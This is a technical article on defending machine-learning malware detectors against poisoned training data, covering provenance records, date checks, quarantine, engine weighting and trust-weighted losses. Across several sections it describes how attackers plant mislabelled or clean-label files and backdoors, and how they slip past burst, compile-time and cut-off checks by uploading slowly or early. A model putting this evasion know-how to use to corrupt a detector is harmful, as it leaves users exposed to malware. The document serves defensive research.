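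Outsiders can falsify some fields more easily than others. The vendor computes the hash and reads the arrival time from its own clock, so an outsider has little influence on either. The vendor knows which partner's account delivered a file, although somebody may have broken into the account. The submitter chooses the file name. VirusTotal warns that malware authors can fake the creation date inside a file. For the origin of a partner's file, the vendor usually has only the partner's statement.

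It helps to record who supplied the value in each field. The entry "Partner 7 reported that this file came from a honeypot" is true if Partner 7 reported it, even if the file came from somewhere else. If the vendor shortens the entry to "honeypot", it records the partner's claim as its own observation.

### Removing a bad source from the detector

The record is most useful when a source turns out to be bad. Suppose Partner 7 tells the vendor in September that intruders controlled its systems from 1 to 20 March. The vendor searches for every sighting from Partner 7 in those weeks and finds 52,000 files. Other sources had sent the vendor 31,000 of these before 1 March, so the intruders are unlikely to have made them during the break-in. The vendor sets aside the other 21,000. The password stealer is among them, because its earlier upload on 3 March also falls within the break-in.

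The vendor then runs a separate search for labels from Partner 7, which may have supplied verdicts on files that arrived through other sources. The intruders could have changed those verdicts too. The vendor can keep these files but has to relabel them from other evidence.

Next, the vendor finds the snapshots that held any of the suspect files or labels, and the detectors it trained on them. It also has to find indirect effects. If it used detector 8.1 to label new files in May, some of the detector's errors may have passed into the May training set, even though Partner 7 never handled those files. The NSA guidance raises a similar problem with models built on other models, and advises organisations to track training data through each model's lineage.

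Deleting the files does not repair a detector that has already learned from them. The Help Net Security article calls provenance an "undo button" and recommends that organisations be able to reverse a whole import in minutes. Reversing an import works for GitHub's warnings about malicious packages, because each warning is a separate database entry. But in a trained classifier, each file has influenced the same trees or weights as millions of others. NIST lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to repair a model with a backdoor. Training a new detector from scratch without the suspect files is the most thorough repair, provided the vendor has found all of them and still has the rest of the training set.

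While the new detector is training, the vendor could go back to the last one it trained before March, though by September that detector would be more than six months out of date. The sooner a vendor learns of a bad source, the more useful its older detectors are as a stopgap.

A vendor will often notice a bad verdict before it knows of any bad source. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack on a finished model back to the training samples responsible. Suppose a vendor finds ransomware that its detector misses, and poison forensics points to 40 harmless utilities in the training set. If the provenance records show that 38 of them came from two submitters, the vendor can search for everything else those two sent.

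A search by exact hash alone would miss much of a campaign. NIST describes an incident from the MITRE catalogue in which somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused the family to be misclassified. Each variant had its own hash, so an investigator who found one would need the submitters, dates and similarity hashes to find the others.

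### What official guidance asks for

Official bodies have recommended provenance records for training data in general but have not published a design for malware samples. The NSA guidance, issued in May 2025 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, is the most detailed. Besides the signed log and the checks before training, it advises organisations to consider requiring data suppliers to formally certify that their data contains no known compromised material.

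Some of this advice fits a malware vendor badly. Under the guidance, organisations should use only authoritative sources as far as possible and should not store suspicious data, but a malware vendor collects suspicious data on purpose, and much of it comes from criminals. A partner cannot usefully certify that its feed contains nothing malicious, though it could certify where each file came from, as Batchelder and Jia recommended in 2013.

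NIST's March 2025 taxonomy uses malware classification as an example of clean-label poisoning. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggests access controls, data cleaning, and provenance and integrity attestation to reduce the risk, but it doesn't specify which facts about a sample to attest.

MITRE added a mitigation called "Maintain AI Dataset Provenance" to its catalogue in March 2025 and revised it in July 2026. The mitigation is to keep a detailed history of each dataset, including its source and every modification. A related entry recommends an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that went into building a system, partly so that an organisation can respond quickly to reported vulnerabilities. Because the provenance mitigation covers whole datasets, a vendor could arguably satisfy it by writing "VirusTotal feed, March 2026" beside several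 million files. With only that entry, the vendor could remove the whole month's uploads but could not identify the files from one submitter.

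## Dates and first-seen checks

A provenance record can hold half a dozen dates for one file, and they vary widely in reliability. The compile time is one of the least reliable. VirusTotal calls it the creation date and warns that malware authors can fake it.

### Who controls each date

| Date | Who sets it | What an outsider can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Compile time | The developer's build tool, which writes it into the file | Set it to any date, past or future |
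| Signing time | The signer's computer, or a time-stamping service that countersigns | Choose any date on the signer's own computer, but not on the service's |
| First sighting in the wild | Whoever first reported the file from a real machine or website | Falsify it by controlling the machine that reports |
| First upload | VirusTotal's clock | Choose when to upload, but not backdate the upload |
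| Vendor's own first sighting | The vendor's clock | Choose when to send the file, but not backdate its arrival |
| Last scan | VirusTotal's clock | Make it more recent by having the file scanned again |

If a file's signing time comes only from the publisher's computer, it is whatever that computer's clock was set to. Many publishers therefore also ask a time-stamping service to countersign, which adds the time from the service's own clock. That date is good evidence that the signed file existed by then, unless somebody has broken into the service.

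The date a file was first seen in the wild is harder to judge. VirusTotal publishes this date, but does not explain in its list of attributes who made the observation. A vendor that stores the date should mark it as VirusTotal's claim, not the vendor's own observation.

The sample record in VirusTotal's documentation shows how the dates normally fit together. The file's creation date is 12 May 2020, and VirusTotal first received it on 14 June at 11:40. The latest submission came less than two hours later, and by then three sources had sent the file. Three antivirus engines flagged the file as malicious even though its dates are in a sensible order.

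### What a first sighting proves

If a trusted observer first recorded a file on 3 March, that date proves only that the file existed by then. If several trusted observers have recorded the same file, the earliest date is the most informative. Combining observers helps because some malware reaches VirusTotal before it reaches a vendor's customers, and some reaches the customers first.

A recent first sighting doesn't prove that a file is new. An employee might have uploaded a payroll tool last week that the company has used since 2011. The date is also recorded for a hash rather than a program, so an old virus that changes with every copy keeps getting new first-seen dates.

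An early first sighting doesn't prove that a file is harmless either. The password stealer in the last section's invented record was in the vendor's collection for 111 days before an analyst identified it.

An attacker cannot give a file made in June a first-seen date in January without altering the observer's records. The vendor in the Partner 7 example relied on this when it cleared the files it already had before the break-in.

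### Dates in an impossible order

A developer compiles a program, then signs it, and only then can anyone else see the signed file. If the dates are accurate, the compile time is no later than the signing time, and the signing time is no later than the first sighting. If a vendor first saw a file on 3 March but the file lists a compile time of 20 May of the same year, the compile time is false.

Some date contradictions appear only inside the file. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of how researchers test Android malware detectors, suggested checking whether an app contains features that did not exist at its supposed release date. An app dated 2014 that uses a function added to Android in 2016 must have the wrong date.

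Files can fail these checks even when nobody has faked their dates. A developer's clock may be wrong, or a tool may record local time where the vendor expects universal time, so it makes sense to ignore differences of about a day. Reproducible builds cause many more failures. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. A real compile time would differ on every run, so the tools replace it with a fixed value or a number calculated from the file's contents. Microsoft has used calculated numbers for components of Windows 10.

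The compile-time field in a Windows program stores the number of seconds since 1970 and can represent dates up to 2106. If the value is effectively random, it has about a 58% chance of giving a date later than October 2026.

Pendlebury and colleagues advised researchers to discard files with impossible dates, such as dates in the future. That is reasonable for a research dataset, which can spare them, but a vendor that did the same might discard parts of the operating system its customers run. A vendor would do better to keep the file, ignore its compile time and use the date the vendor first saw it.

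The check also catches only compile times that are too late, so a file made yesterday with a claimed compile time in 2019 passes.

### A burst of new files from one submitter

For this check, the vendor counts the previously unseen files each submitter sends each week and compares that count with the submitter's usual number. It leaves out files that other people had already sent, because resubmitting known files is normal.

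The vendor has to group files by submitter, so VirusTotal's public submission counts are little help. The vendor needs the subscribers' submission records or equivalent records of its own.

Software releases are the most common innocent cause of a burst of new files. A software maker that uploads a new version in 30 languages for three types of processor, with 40 program files in each, sends 3,600 new files from one account in an afternoon. A researcher who donates an old collection causes a similar burst, and the files look new even if they are ten years old. A release usually carries its publisher's signature, and customers' machines start reporting its files within days. The vendor can therefore set a burst aside until this evidence arrives.

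An attacker can avoid the check by submitting files slowly. Poisoning 0.06% of a training set the size of EMBER2024's takes 1,600 files. If the attacker spreads them over 40 accounts and 180 days, each account sends one file every four or five days. The attacker who planted clean files on VirusTotal in 2013 averaged about seven a day in the first six weeks, though many of the files reached Microsoft on a single day.

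### One compile time on many files

Files from independent developers should have different compile times, so the vendor can group files by compile time, to the second, and look for large groups. If a million files were compiled at random moments during one year, chance alone would produce about 16,000 pairs with the same second, but almost never a group of five. Developers work mostly during office hours, which makes coincidences somewhat more common, but a group of 500 still needs an explanation.

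A suspicious compile time often has an innocent explanation. Popular tools for making installers copy the same ready-made program into every installer, including its compile time, so thousands of unrelated products share it. Older versions of the Delphi compiler stamped the same June 1992 date on every program. Some reproducible builds set the compile time to zero. A vendor can list these common values and exclude them from the check.

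Anyone who knows about the check can avoid it by giving each planted file a different compile time. The check is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and some attackers are careless.

### A cut-off by first-seen date

A vendor using a cut-off trains only on files first seen before a chosen date. If the cut-off is 31 May, an attacker who learns on 1 June that the vendor is about to retrain is too late to add files to that round. The vendor has to use first-seen dates from observers it trusts. If it used compile times, an attacker could forge one so that a file uploaded on 5 June counted as five years old.

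A cut-off also excludes benign files. A browser update released on 2 June will be missing from the training set, even if millions of customers install it that week, so the new detector is a little more likely to flag it by mistake. If the vendor sets the cut-off weeks or months before training, the cut-off becomes a waiting period, which the next section covers.

### The ransomware variants on VirusTotal

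MITRE's catalogue, from which NIST took the ransomware incident, lists it under the name "VirusTotal Poisoning" and dates it to 2020. McAfee's Advanced Threat Research team noticed an unusual rise in reports of the family and found that many samples had arrived on the sharing platform within a short time. Somebody had made all of them from one original sample, and they had equivalent text strings, code that was between 74% and 98% similar, and the same compile time.

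The attacker needed only the public upload form. Most of the variants would not run, yet several vendors began to classify them as members of the ransomware family. According to MITRE, the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to recognise the family.

The compile-time check would have fired immediately. A check on bursts would have fired if the samples came from a few accounts, but MITRE does not give the number of samples or submitters, or say how long the "short" time was. A vendor that also counted new files per malware family would not need to know the submitters, and a rise of that kind alerted McAfee. MITRE mentions no dates in an impossible order. A cut-off would have kept the variants out of one training run but not the next. Because the variants were so similar, a cap on near-duplicates (almost identical files) would also have applied to them. The section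 on weighting covers this cap.

MITRE's record of the incident is weak evidence of harm. MITRE cites no outside report and does not identify any detector that became less accurate. A classifier trained on many broken copies of one program could plausibly learn the wrong features of the family, but nobody has published a measurement of this effect. MITRE lists the culprit as unknown, and the motive is also unclear. Someone may have been testing a tool on the antivirus engines without thinking about training data.

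### Training on the past, testing on the future

Dates also affect whether a vendor can trust its test results. Researchers often test a classifier by cross-validation, in which they shuffle all their files, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has served as the test. Shuffling means the classifier may be trained on files from 2016 and then tested on files from 2014. The training files will probably also include some member of every malware family in the test, whereas a detector in use keeps encountering families that did not exist when the vendor trained it.

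Pendlebury and colleagues measured the difference on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the fraction of malware it caught with the fraction of its alarms that were right, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They tested two published classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, first by cross-validation and then by training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the two later years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 in *TESSERACT*, the extended version of the study. They kept Drebin and replaced MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

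| How the researchers chose training and test files | Drebin, 2018 study | MaMaDroid, 2018 study | Drebin, 2024 study | DeepDrebin, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on shuffled files | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Goodware and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Training files all older than test files | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

This work supports two rules. Every training file must be older than every test file, as earlier researchers had already proposed, and the goodware and malware in each test period must come from the same dates. If the malware is older than the goodware, a classifier can separate the two by which apps use newer Android functions, without learning anything about malicious behavior. This mismatch inflated the scores in the 2018 study. In the 2024 study it lowered Drebin's scores and left DeepDrebin's almost unchanged,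 so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

Kan and colleagues extend the second rule to training data, where breaking it may make the classifier sensitive to irrelevant features. A vendor that combines sources could easily break it. If the malware comes from this month's public uploads and the goodware from a three-year-old copy of a software repository, the classifier may learn to treat new files as suspicious.

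In the 2018 study, the neural network seemed to age better than the other classifiers. Kan and colleagues corrected this impression in the later study, where they averaged the monthly F1 scores over the test period. The neural network, DeepDrebin, was slightly ahead of Drebin for the first two years (0.64 to 0.61) but level with it over all four (0.49 to 0.50). Retraining every month on all the new apps raised the four-year averages to 0.82 for DeepDrebin and 0.79 for Drebin.

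Windows detectors seem to age more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained a classifier on three months of the older EMBER dataset, from 2017, and it averaged 0.80 over the following 21 months. They counted a file as malware only if at least 40 engines flagged it, which probably left out the malware that is hardest to recognise, so the true decline may be steeper.

Time order also matters for poisoning. Suppose an attacker plants 600 variants of one malicious program, all wrongly labelled benign. In each round of ten-fold cross-validation, about 540 are in the training set and 60 are in the test set. The classifier passes those 60, the test counts them as correct, and the poisoning makes the detector look better. If the vendor instead tests on files first seen after its training cut-off, and the cut-off falls before the upload, all 600 are in the test set. A detector that has never seen them may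 flag many, and an analyst can investigate the cluster of disagreements with the labels. Clean-label files would cause less disagreement because they really are harmless.

All of this depends on the dates being right. Pendlebury and colleagues used a date stored inside each app, as the dataset's maintainers recommended, and compared it with VirusTotal's first-seen date for 25,000 apps, about a fifth of their collection. The two always matched within the period they studied. This suggests the internal dates were reliable for ordinary apps from those years, but an attacker who expected a vendor to sort files by an internal date could change it. In general, Pendlebury and colleagues recommended using the most reliable date available, such as VirusTotal's first-seen date.

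### The patient attacker

An attacker can get past any first-seen cut-off by uploading files early. Files uploaded in January will be six months old in July, and their first-seen dates will be accurate.

Waiting has some drawbacks for the attacker, who has to choose the planted pattern months ahead and hope that the vendor's features still register it when training begins. Antivirus engines have more time to rescan the files and change their verdicts, and analysts have more time to notice them. The delay also rules out some attacks. Someone who wants a detector to flag a rival's new product in its launch week cannot plant copies of an unfinished program, although files resembling the previous version might work. A backdoor suits a patient attacker much better because it also works for malware written later.

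The vendor can still look at what happened after the first sighting. Many machines will report a popular program over the following months, while a planted file may be uploaded once and never seen again. But much goodware is just as rare, and an attacker can upload a file again from other accounts or run it on a few rented computers. If the vendor trusts a file more only because it is old, an attacker can gain that trust by uploading the file and waiting.

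## Holding samples back until their labels settle

Quarantine means keeping a collected sample out of training until it meets set conditions. The simplest form admits only samples first seen at least some weeks before training, but an attacker can satisfy that rule by uploading early. The delay is more useful if the vendor uses it to gather evidence about the file. Quarantine applies only to training, so the vendor can still block a plainly dangerous file's hash on customers' machines the day the file arrives.

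### Why a new file's label is unreliable

When a file first reaches VirusTotal, each engine scans it with the signatures and models it has that day. New malware often matches none of them. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian et al., 2015) cites an earlier study in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within 24 hours, 72% within a week and 93% within a month.

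Miller and colleagues studied 1.1 million programs that people submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Among programs with more than one scan, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost five or more. At first, no engine flagged 6,873 of the programs, but enough engines later did for them to count as malicious. Miller and colleagues concluded that vendors would rather miss malware than flag harmless software. *Android Malware Detection with Weak Ground Truth Data* likewise treats a malware label as much more precise than a benign one. A vendor therefore has good reason to demand more evidence before accepting a new file as goodware.

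Early labels also weaken the detector. Miller and colleagues retrained a classifier every week and tested it on the following week's files, with the threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless programs. It caught 72% of malware when trained on the labels available at the time and 91% when trained on labels from months later. No vendor could reach 91% in practice, because the later labels do not exist at training time.

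They then supplied the final labels after a fixed delay. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier caught 84% of malware when the final labels came after one week, 80% when they came after four weeks, and 76% without them. Files stayed in the training set with provisional labels until the final ones arrived, so the experiment measures the value of correct labels, not of quarantine itself. It does show that a vendor detects less malware if it waits longer than necessary for final labels.

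### A year of daily scans

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) provide the most detailed record of changing verdicts in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, which describes the daily rescanning experiment mentioned earlier. They chose 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018, about half of which had no detections that day. They had VirusTotal rescan every program daily for 396 days and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines.

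The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. Roughly two-thirds of these changes were brief reversals, in which an engine changed its verdict and then changed it back at the next scan. Most changes followed an engine update, but in 15% of cases an engine gave a different verdict on the same file with the same version and update date. On one day, one engine briefly reversed its verdict on 3,739 files, a quarter of the collection, apparently because VirusTotal had run a different version of the engine.

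Waiting did little to settle individual engines' verdicts. By day 50, all the engines had stopped changing their verdicts on only 9.4% of the files. That is a strict test, since a single change by any of the 65 engines is enough to fail it. Labels that combine the verdicts were far more stable, as long as the threshold was neither very low nor very high.

| Detections needed to call a file malicious | Files whose label changed at least once in 396 days |
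|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Any threshold from 2 to 31 kept the share below 10%. Choosing within that range involves another trade-off, because requiring more engines makes a malicious label more certain but misses much more malware, according to *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a large Android dataset.

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal and found that 104 relied on a single scan of each file. Of the 93 that explained their labelling method, 50 called a file malicious if at least one engine flagged it. The few papers that waited for labels to settle waited from ten days to more than two years.

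Android labels change too. *LAMDA* (2025) updated the records of over a million Android samples and warned that fixed labels can quickly become obsolete. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* tested the tools that derive family names from VirusTotal's results and found that these names also change over time.

### How EMBER2024 waited

EMBER2024 used a simple form of quarantine, in which a file could count as benign only if VirusTotal scanned it at least 30 days after its first upload. Suppose someone first uploads a PDF on 1 March 2024. Joyce and colleagues fetch its VirusTotal report within a day, and no engine flags it. They fetch the report again in June and request a new scan if VirusTotal has not scanned the PDF on or after 31 March.

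The latest verdicts then determine what happens to the PDF under the labelling rule described earlier. It can join the benign class if it has no detections, or the malicious class if it has five unrelated detections. If only two engines flag it, Joyce and colleagues discard it.

The "challenge" set from Joyce and colleagues contains 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that later met the test for malware. If they had applied their rules to the first day's reports, all of these files would have qualified as goodware, adding mislabelled files equal to about 0.24% of the training set. There is no sign that anyone planted them, and accidental errors are likely to do less damage than chosen ones. But Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, found that malware mislabelled as goodware, at 0.5% of the training data, raised the share of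 such malware that the retrained classifier missed from 26.1% to 92.8%.

PDFs made up 2% of the main dataset but 13% of the challenge set. This suggests that engines are slower to recognise malicious documents than malicious programs, so a vendor might hold documents back for longer.

The procedure does less to correct harmless files mislabeled as malware. Joyce and colleagues guaranteed a later scan only for suspected goodware, so if five unrelated engines wrongly flag a harmless program on its first day, it can enter the malicious class without another scan. Engines miss malware far more often than they flag harmless files, so this is a sensible way to save scans for an ordinary dataset, but it is a weakness if somebody is trying to get harmless files flagged.

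The benign rule uses a threshold of one detection, the least stable of the low thresholds, so a single engine's one-day mistake can disqualify a harmless file. When Zhu and colleagues ignored brief reversals in an engine's verdict, the number of files in their data that no engine ever flagged rose from 1,352 to 5,289. They recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days to find such reversals.

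### A fuller quarantine procedure

The procedure below keeps EMBER2024's thresholds and adds repeated scans, evidence from outside the engines and stricter rules for low-trust sources. Its other numbers are illustrative. "High trust" means that the vendor can authenticate the file's origin and has had good experience with that origin, as with a software maker's own release feed. "Low trust" covers public uploads, honeypots, partner files of unknown origin and files reported by only a few customers' machines.

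```
ON ARRIVAL
  save the provenance record and hold the file
  scan it with all engines and run it in a sandbox

DURING THE HOLD (30 days if high trust, 90 if low trust)
  rescan the file at intervals
  record later sightings from independent origins
  if the evidence conflicts, send the file to an analyst

AT THE END OF THE HOLD
  E = unrelated engines that flag the file
      on at least 2 of 3 consecutive days

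  if an analyst has reached a verdict:
      release with the analyst's label
  else if E >= 5 and (high trust or sandbox shows harm):
      release as malicious
  else if E = 0 and sandbox shows no harm
       and (high trust or 2+ later independent sightings):
      release as benign
  else if the vendor has held the file for under 180 days:
      keep holding
  else:
      archive it and do not train on it
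```

Every file with a new hash enters the hold. A file can also return to it, for example if the vendor learns that intruders controlled the partner that supplied it.

VirusTotal limits how many files a user can rescan each day, so a vendor has to choose which to scan first. In *Measure Twice, Quarantine Once*, a talk from the security company FireEye, Krisiloff reported that machine-learning models can generally predict which files' detections will change. Using the rescans on those files gave more accurate labels sooner than waiting for the engines to agree.

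A sandbox can provide evidence missing from an engine's scan. Helped by reviewers, Miller and colleagues' classifier caught 89% of malware with sandbox results and 84% without them. The sandbox rule matters most for low-trust files that the engines flag. Many vendors flagged the clean files planted on VirusTotal in 2013, and a sandbox would have had a good chance of showing they were harmless. But some malware stays inactive in a sandbox, so a clean run should not be enough to release a low-trust file as goodware.

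Analysts can review only a small share of held files. Miller and colleagues simulated reviewers who received programs that no engine had flagged but that the current classifier scored as most suspicious, short of the score at which it labelled them malicious automatically. An average of 80 reviews a day raised detection from 72% to 89% at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Each simulated review returned the label that the engines would support months later. The experiment therefore shows the value of learning the engines' eventual verdict early, but not whether a person would catch a file that the engines never detect.

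Choosing files by the classifier's own suspicion is also risky, because a classifier that an attacker has already poisoned may give related files low scores and keep them out of the queue. A vendor can reduce this risk by sending analysts some low-trust files at random.

The invented password stealer from the section on provenance records arrived by public upload on 3 March, and no engine flagged it. The vendor in that example labelled it benign on 2 April, so a 30-day wait alone did not help. The rules for low-trust files would hold it until 1 June. By then the program had appeared on one customer's machine. Partner 7 had also sent a copy, but that copy would not count because it may have come from VirusTotal. With only one later independent sighting, the file would stay in quarantine, and the analyst would identify it on 22 June. But if its maker had run it on a second customer machine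 in April, and the sandbox had missed the password theft, the vendor would have released it as goodware on 1 June.

Some files never qualify. The vendor should archive them with their provenance records rather than assume they are harmless, because an analyst may later find evidence that settles the label. Miller and colleagues made that assumption in their design, labelling a program benign if no engine flagged it, the classifier did not score it as suspicious enough and no reviewer saw it. Archiving avoids mislabelling malware this way, but it also loses some benign files, particularly rare ones. A later section covers that loss and the size of the backlog.

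### Weighting the engines

Counting detections treats every engine as equally reliable. *Better Malware Ground Truth* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2015) proposed estimating each engine's reliability from the verdicts themselves. Its model assumes that every file has a hidden true label, which each engine reports with some error.

In its basic form, this method uses expectation maximisation. It starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority verdict, and uses that guess to estimate how often each engine catches malware and how often it flags goodware. It then recalculates the probability that each file is malicious, giving more weight to the engines that now look more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

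An engine's weight depends on the ratio of its detection rate on malware to its false positive rate on goodware. Suppose engine A flags 80% of malware and 1% of goodware. A detection by A is 80 times as likely if the file is malicious, so it multiplies the odds of malware by 80. Engine B flags 90% of malware but also 30% of goodware, so its detection multiplies the odds by only 3. Detections by A and B together multiply the odds by 240, about the same as detections by five engines like B (243), but a simple count would give one file a score of 2 and the other a score of 5.

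Kantchelian and colleagues tested the model on 279,327 programs from VirusTotal, where it outperformed rules that only counted detections. They also tried a supervised version, a logistic regression that learns the engines' weights from files with known labels, and found that as few as 100 such files could be enough. A vendor could take these files from its reference set, the small collection whose origins and labels it has verified.

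The multiplication is valid only if the engines err independently. If the five engines like B all run the same licensed engine, their detections should count as one, and the odds should rise by a factor of 3 instead of 243. Zhu and colleagues criticised the 2015 model for assuming independence. The five groups of similar engines mentioned earlier contained 16 of the 65 engines. In the largest group, which had six engines, any two gave almost identical sequences of verdicts on about 98% of the files.

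Three of the groups had obvious explanations, such as a shared owner or a licensed engine. Another contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee products, although the three companies are separate. A rule like EMBER2024's, which merges only engines with known ties, would count the three companies separately. Similar verdicts do not prove copying, since good engines should often agree, but a cautious vendor could count each group as one vote. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving engines in such groups less weight.

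An engine's reputation is a poor substitute for measuring its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues examined the nine engines that earlier researchers had chosen as trustworthy and found that one of them, F-Secure, often followed other engines and was less accurate than its reputation suggested. On Android apps, however, F-Secure and several other engines that had followed others on Windows programs tended to lead, so a vendor would need separate weights for each file type.

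The weights also go out of date. VirusTotal added nine engines and removed four while Zhu and colleagues were collecting their data. *Maat* (2020), a study of labelling Android apps, points out that such changes alter the effect of any rule that requires a fixed number of detections. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* addresses a related problem, the shift in agreement between engines over ten years.

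Later methods extend the idea to malware families, since an engine may recognise one family well and another poorly. *EM Meets Malicious Data* (2020) estimates a table of probabilities for each vendor to capture these differences. *ClarAVy*, which Joyce and colleagues used to name families in EMBER2024, uses a Bayesian method to combine the family names that engines give a file, and attaches a confidence score to the result. A vendor could keep a file in quarantine when its score is low.

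### When the engines stay wrong

Waiting works if engines correct their mistakes. Kantchelian and colleagues observed that they do so more often for missed malware than for false alarms. To test accuracy directly, Zhu and colleagues made files whose true labels they knew, including 80 versions of two harmless programs processed with commercial tools that software makers use to protect their code from copying. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of these 80 files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them.

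The false alarm rates on the 80 protected harmless files were much the same after 93 days of scans as on the first day. Over a similar period, the engines got better at detecting 120 malicious files that had gone through the same tools. They raised almost no false alarms on 156 harmless programs without the protection. The 80 files came from two programs, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but they show that a label can stay the same for months and still be wrong.

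A different threshold would not have solved the problem. On the protected files, Zhu and colleagues had to set the threshold between 45 and 55 detections to keep at least 95% of the malicious labels correct, and this caught only about half of the malware. A threshold of five, which suits ordinary programs, would have labelled many harmless protected files malicious.

Engines can also give the same verdict for months. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) built models that imitate commercial antivirus products and tested them against later versions of seven products. Average agreement between the models and the products fell only from 97.53% to 95.94% in seven months. This is indirect evidence about errors, since most of those verdicts were presumably correct, but it suggests that an engine that misjudges a sample could easily still misjudge it seven months later.

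A longer hold can make a false label look better supported. In Kaspersky's 2010 test, up to 14 other companies were flagging its clean files as malicious after ten days. A vendor that scanned those files on the first day would have had more reason to doubt the label than one that waited.

Weighting does not remove errors that the engines share. *AndroTruth* (2025), an Android dataset with labels from experts' reports, warns that tools which combine engines' family names may pass on a mistake that several of them make. Likewise, if most engines are wrong about a type of file, a model that infers the true label from agreement can accept their error and lower the weight of the one engine that was right. Files of verified origin and label can expose the mistake, but only if they include that type of file.

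Label spoofing aims to cause this kind of lasting error; a later section covers the experiments. To catch it, the vendor needs evidence that does not depend on the engines, such as a sandbox run or an analyst's report. Neither a rescan nor an analyst helps against clean-label poisoning, because the labels are already correct. The only remaining defense is to require independent sightings, and an attacker who controls a few customers' machines can meet that requirement.

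## Giving sources different weights in training

A file that passes quarantine enters the training set, where it normally counts as much as any other. A trust weight is a number that sets how much a source's samples count in the training loss. A vendor can use trust weights to keep learning from public uploads without letting a thousand anonymous uploads outweigh 500 files from software makers' own release feeds.

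### The weighted loss

```
loss = ( Σ wᵢ × ℓᵢ ) / ( Σ wᵢ )

ℓᵢ = the classifier's error on file i
wᵢ = the trust weight of the source that supplied file i
```

If partners' files have a weight of 1 and public uploads have a weight of 0.25, four errors on uploads add as much to the loss as one equally bad error on a partner's file. Only the ratios between weights matter here, because doubling every weight leaves the loss unchanged.

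A file seen several times could take its weight from any of the sightings. An attacker can easily run a file once on a customer's machine, so the vendor could require sightings on several independent devices before it gives the file the weight for telemetry. A file and its label can come from different sources, so a cautious rule gives each file the lower of two weights, one for its source and one for whoever supplied its label.

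Weighting sources also changes the balance between malware and goodware. Suppose a training set has five million files of each kind, and uploads supply 4.5 million of the malicious files but only 1.5 million of the benign ones. If the vendor weights uploads at 0.25, malware falls from 50% of the total weight to about 30%, and the classifier becomes more likely to call files benign. The vendor can correct this by rescaling the two classes to their old proportions or by choosing a new detection threshold.

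### What a weight does in trees and in neural networks

Gradient-boosted trees, the type of classifier used in EMBER2024, sort files into groups called leaves and give each leaf a correction to the current prediction. To calculate the correction, the training program adds up the errors of the files in the leaf and divides by a second sum, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a change in the prediction. Each file's trust weight multiplies its contribution to both sums.

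Suppose a leaf holds 30 malicious files from trusted sources and 100 uploads labelled benign. Without weights, malware makes up 23% of the leaf and the correction is towards "benign". If each upload has a weight of 0.25, the 100 uploads count as 25, so malware makes up 55% of the leaf and the correction is towards "malicious".

But if the leaf holds only the 100 uploads, the weight shrinks both sums by the same factor and their ratio barely changes. With typical settings, the first tree's correction for that leaf would be -1.92 without the weight and -1.72 with it. A weight therefore helps most where trusted files contradict the planted ones, and much less in regions of the data that contain only the attacker's files, which is the kind of region a backdoor creates. The weight also makes the program less likely to create such a leaf, because separating low-weight files reduces the loss less,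 and many programs don't allow a leaf whose total weight is too small.

Neural networks learn from small batches of files. For each file in a batch, the training program calculates how to change the network to reduce the error on that file, then multiplies the change by the file's weight. It adds up the weighted changes and applies the total to the network. An upload with a weight of 0.25 has a quarter of the effect it would have with a trusted file's weight of 1.

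The effect of weighting can fade if training goes on too long. A large network may eventually fit every file in the training set, including the planted ones, and weights make no difference once the error is zero. Research cited in *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) found that networks learn the patterns in clean data first and fit wrong examples later. A vendor that uses weights with a neural network should therefore also stop training early, or lower the weights of doubtful sources as training proceeds.

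### Weights that analysts set

The simplest approach is for analysts to set the weights by hand. They might give software makers' release feeds a weight of 1, long-standing customers' devices 0.8, security companies' feeds 0.5, and public uploads and honeypots 0.25. Anyone can check such a list, and an attacker cannot raise a source's weight by behaving well for a while.

The weights are guesses, however. *Decomposing A Neural Learner* (2026) points out that people often choose training weights by rule of thumb, without any probabilistic guarantee. A vendor can improve on a guess by training with several sets of weights and comparing the detectors on newer files with verified labels. Fixed weights also don't change with events, so if intruders take control of the systems of a partner with a weight of 0.5, the partner keeps that weight until somebody notices.

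Analysts can set separate weights for the malicious and benign classes. Most errors by antivirus engines are missed malware, so a benign label on an upload deserves less trust than a malicious one. A vendor worried about defamation might still lower both weights.

### Weights that follow a source's record

A vendor can also let the weight depend on how often a source's labels have proved right. For each source it counts the labels that later evidence confirmed and those that it overturned. A common formula adds a small starting number to each count, so that a newcomer doesn't get a perfect score from three lucky files:

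```
score = ( confirmed + 5 ) / ( confirmed + overturned + 10 )
```

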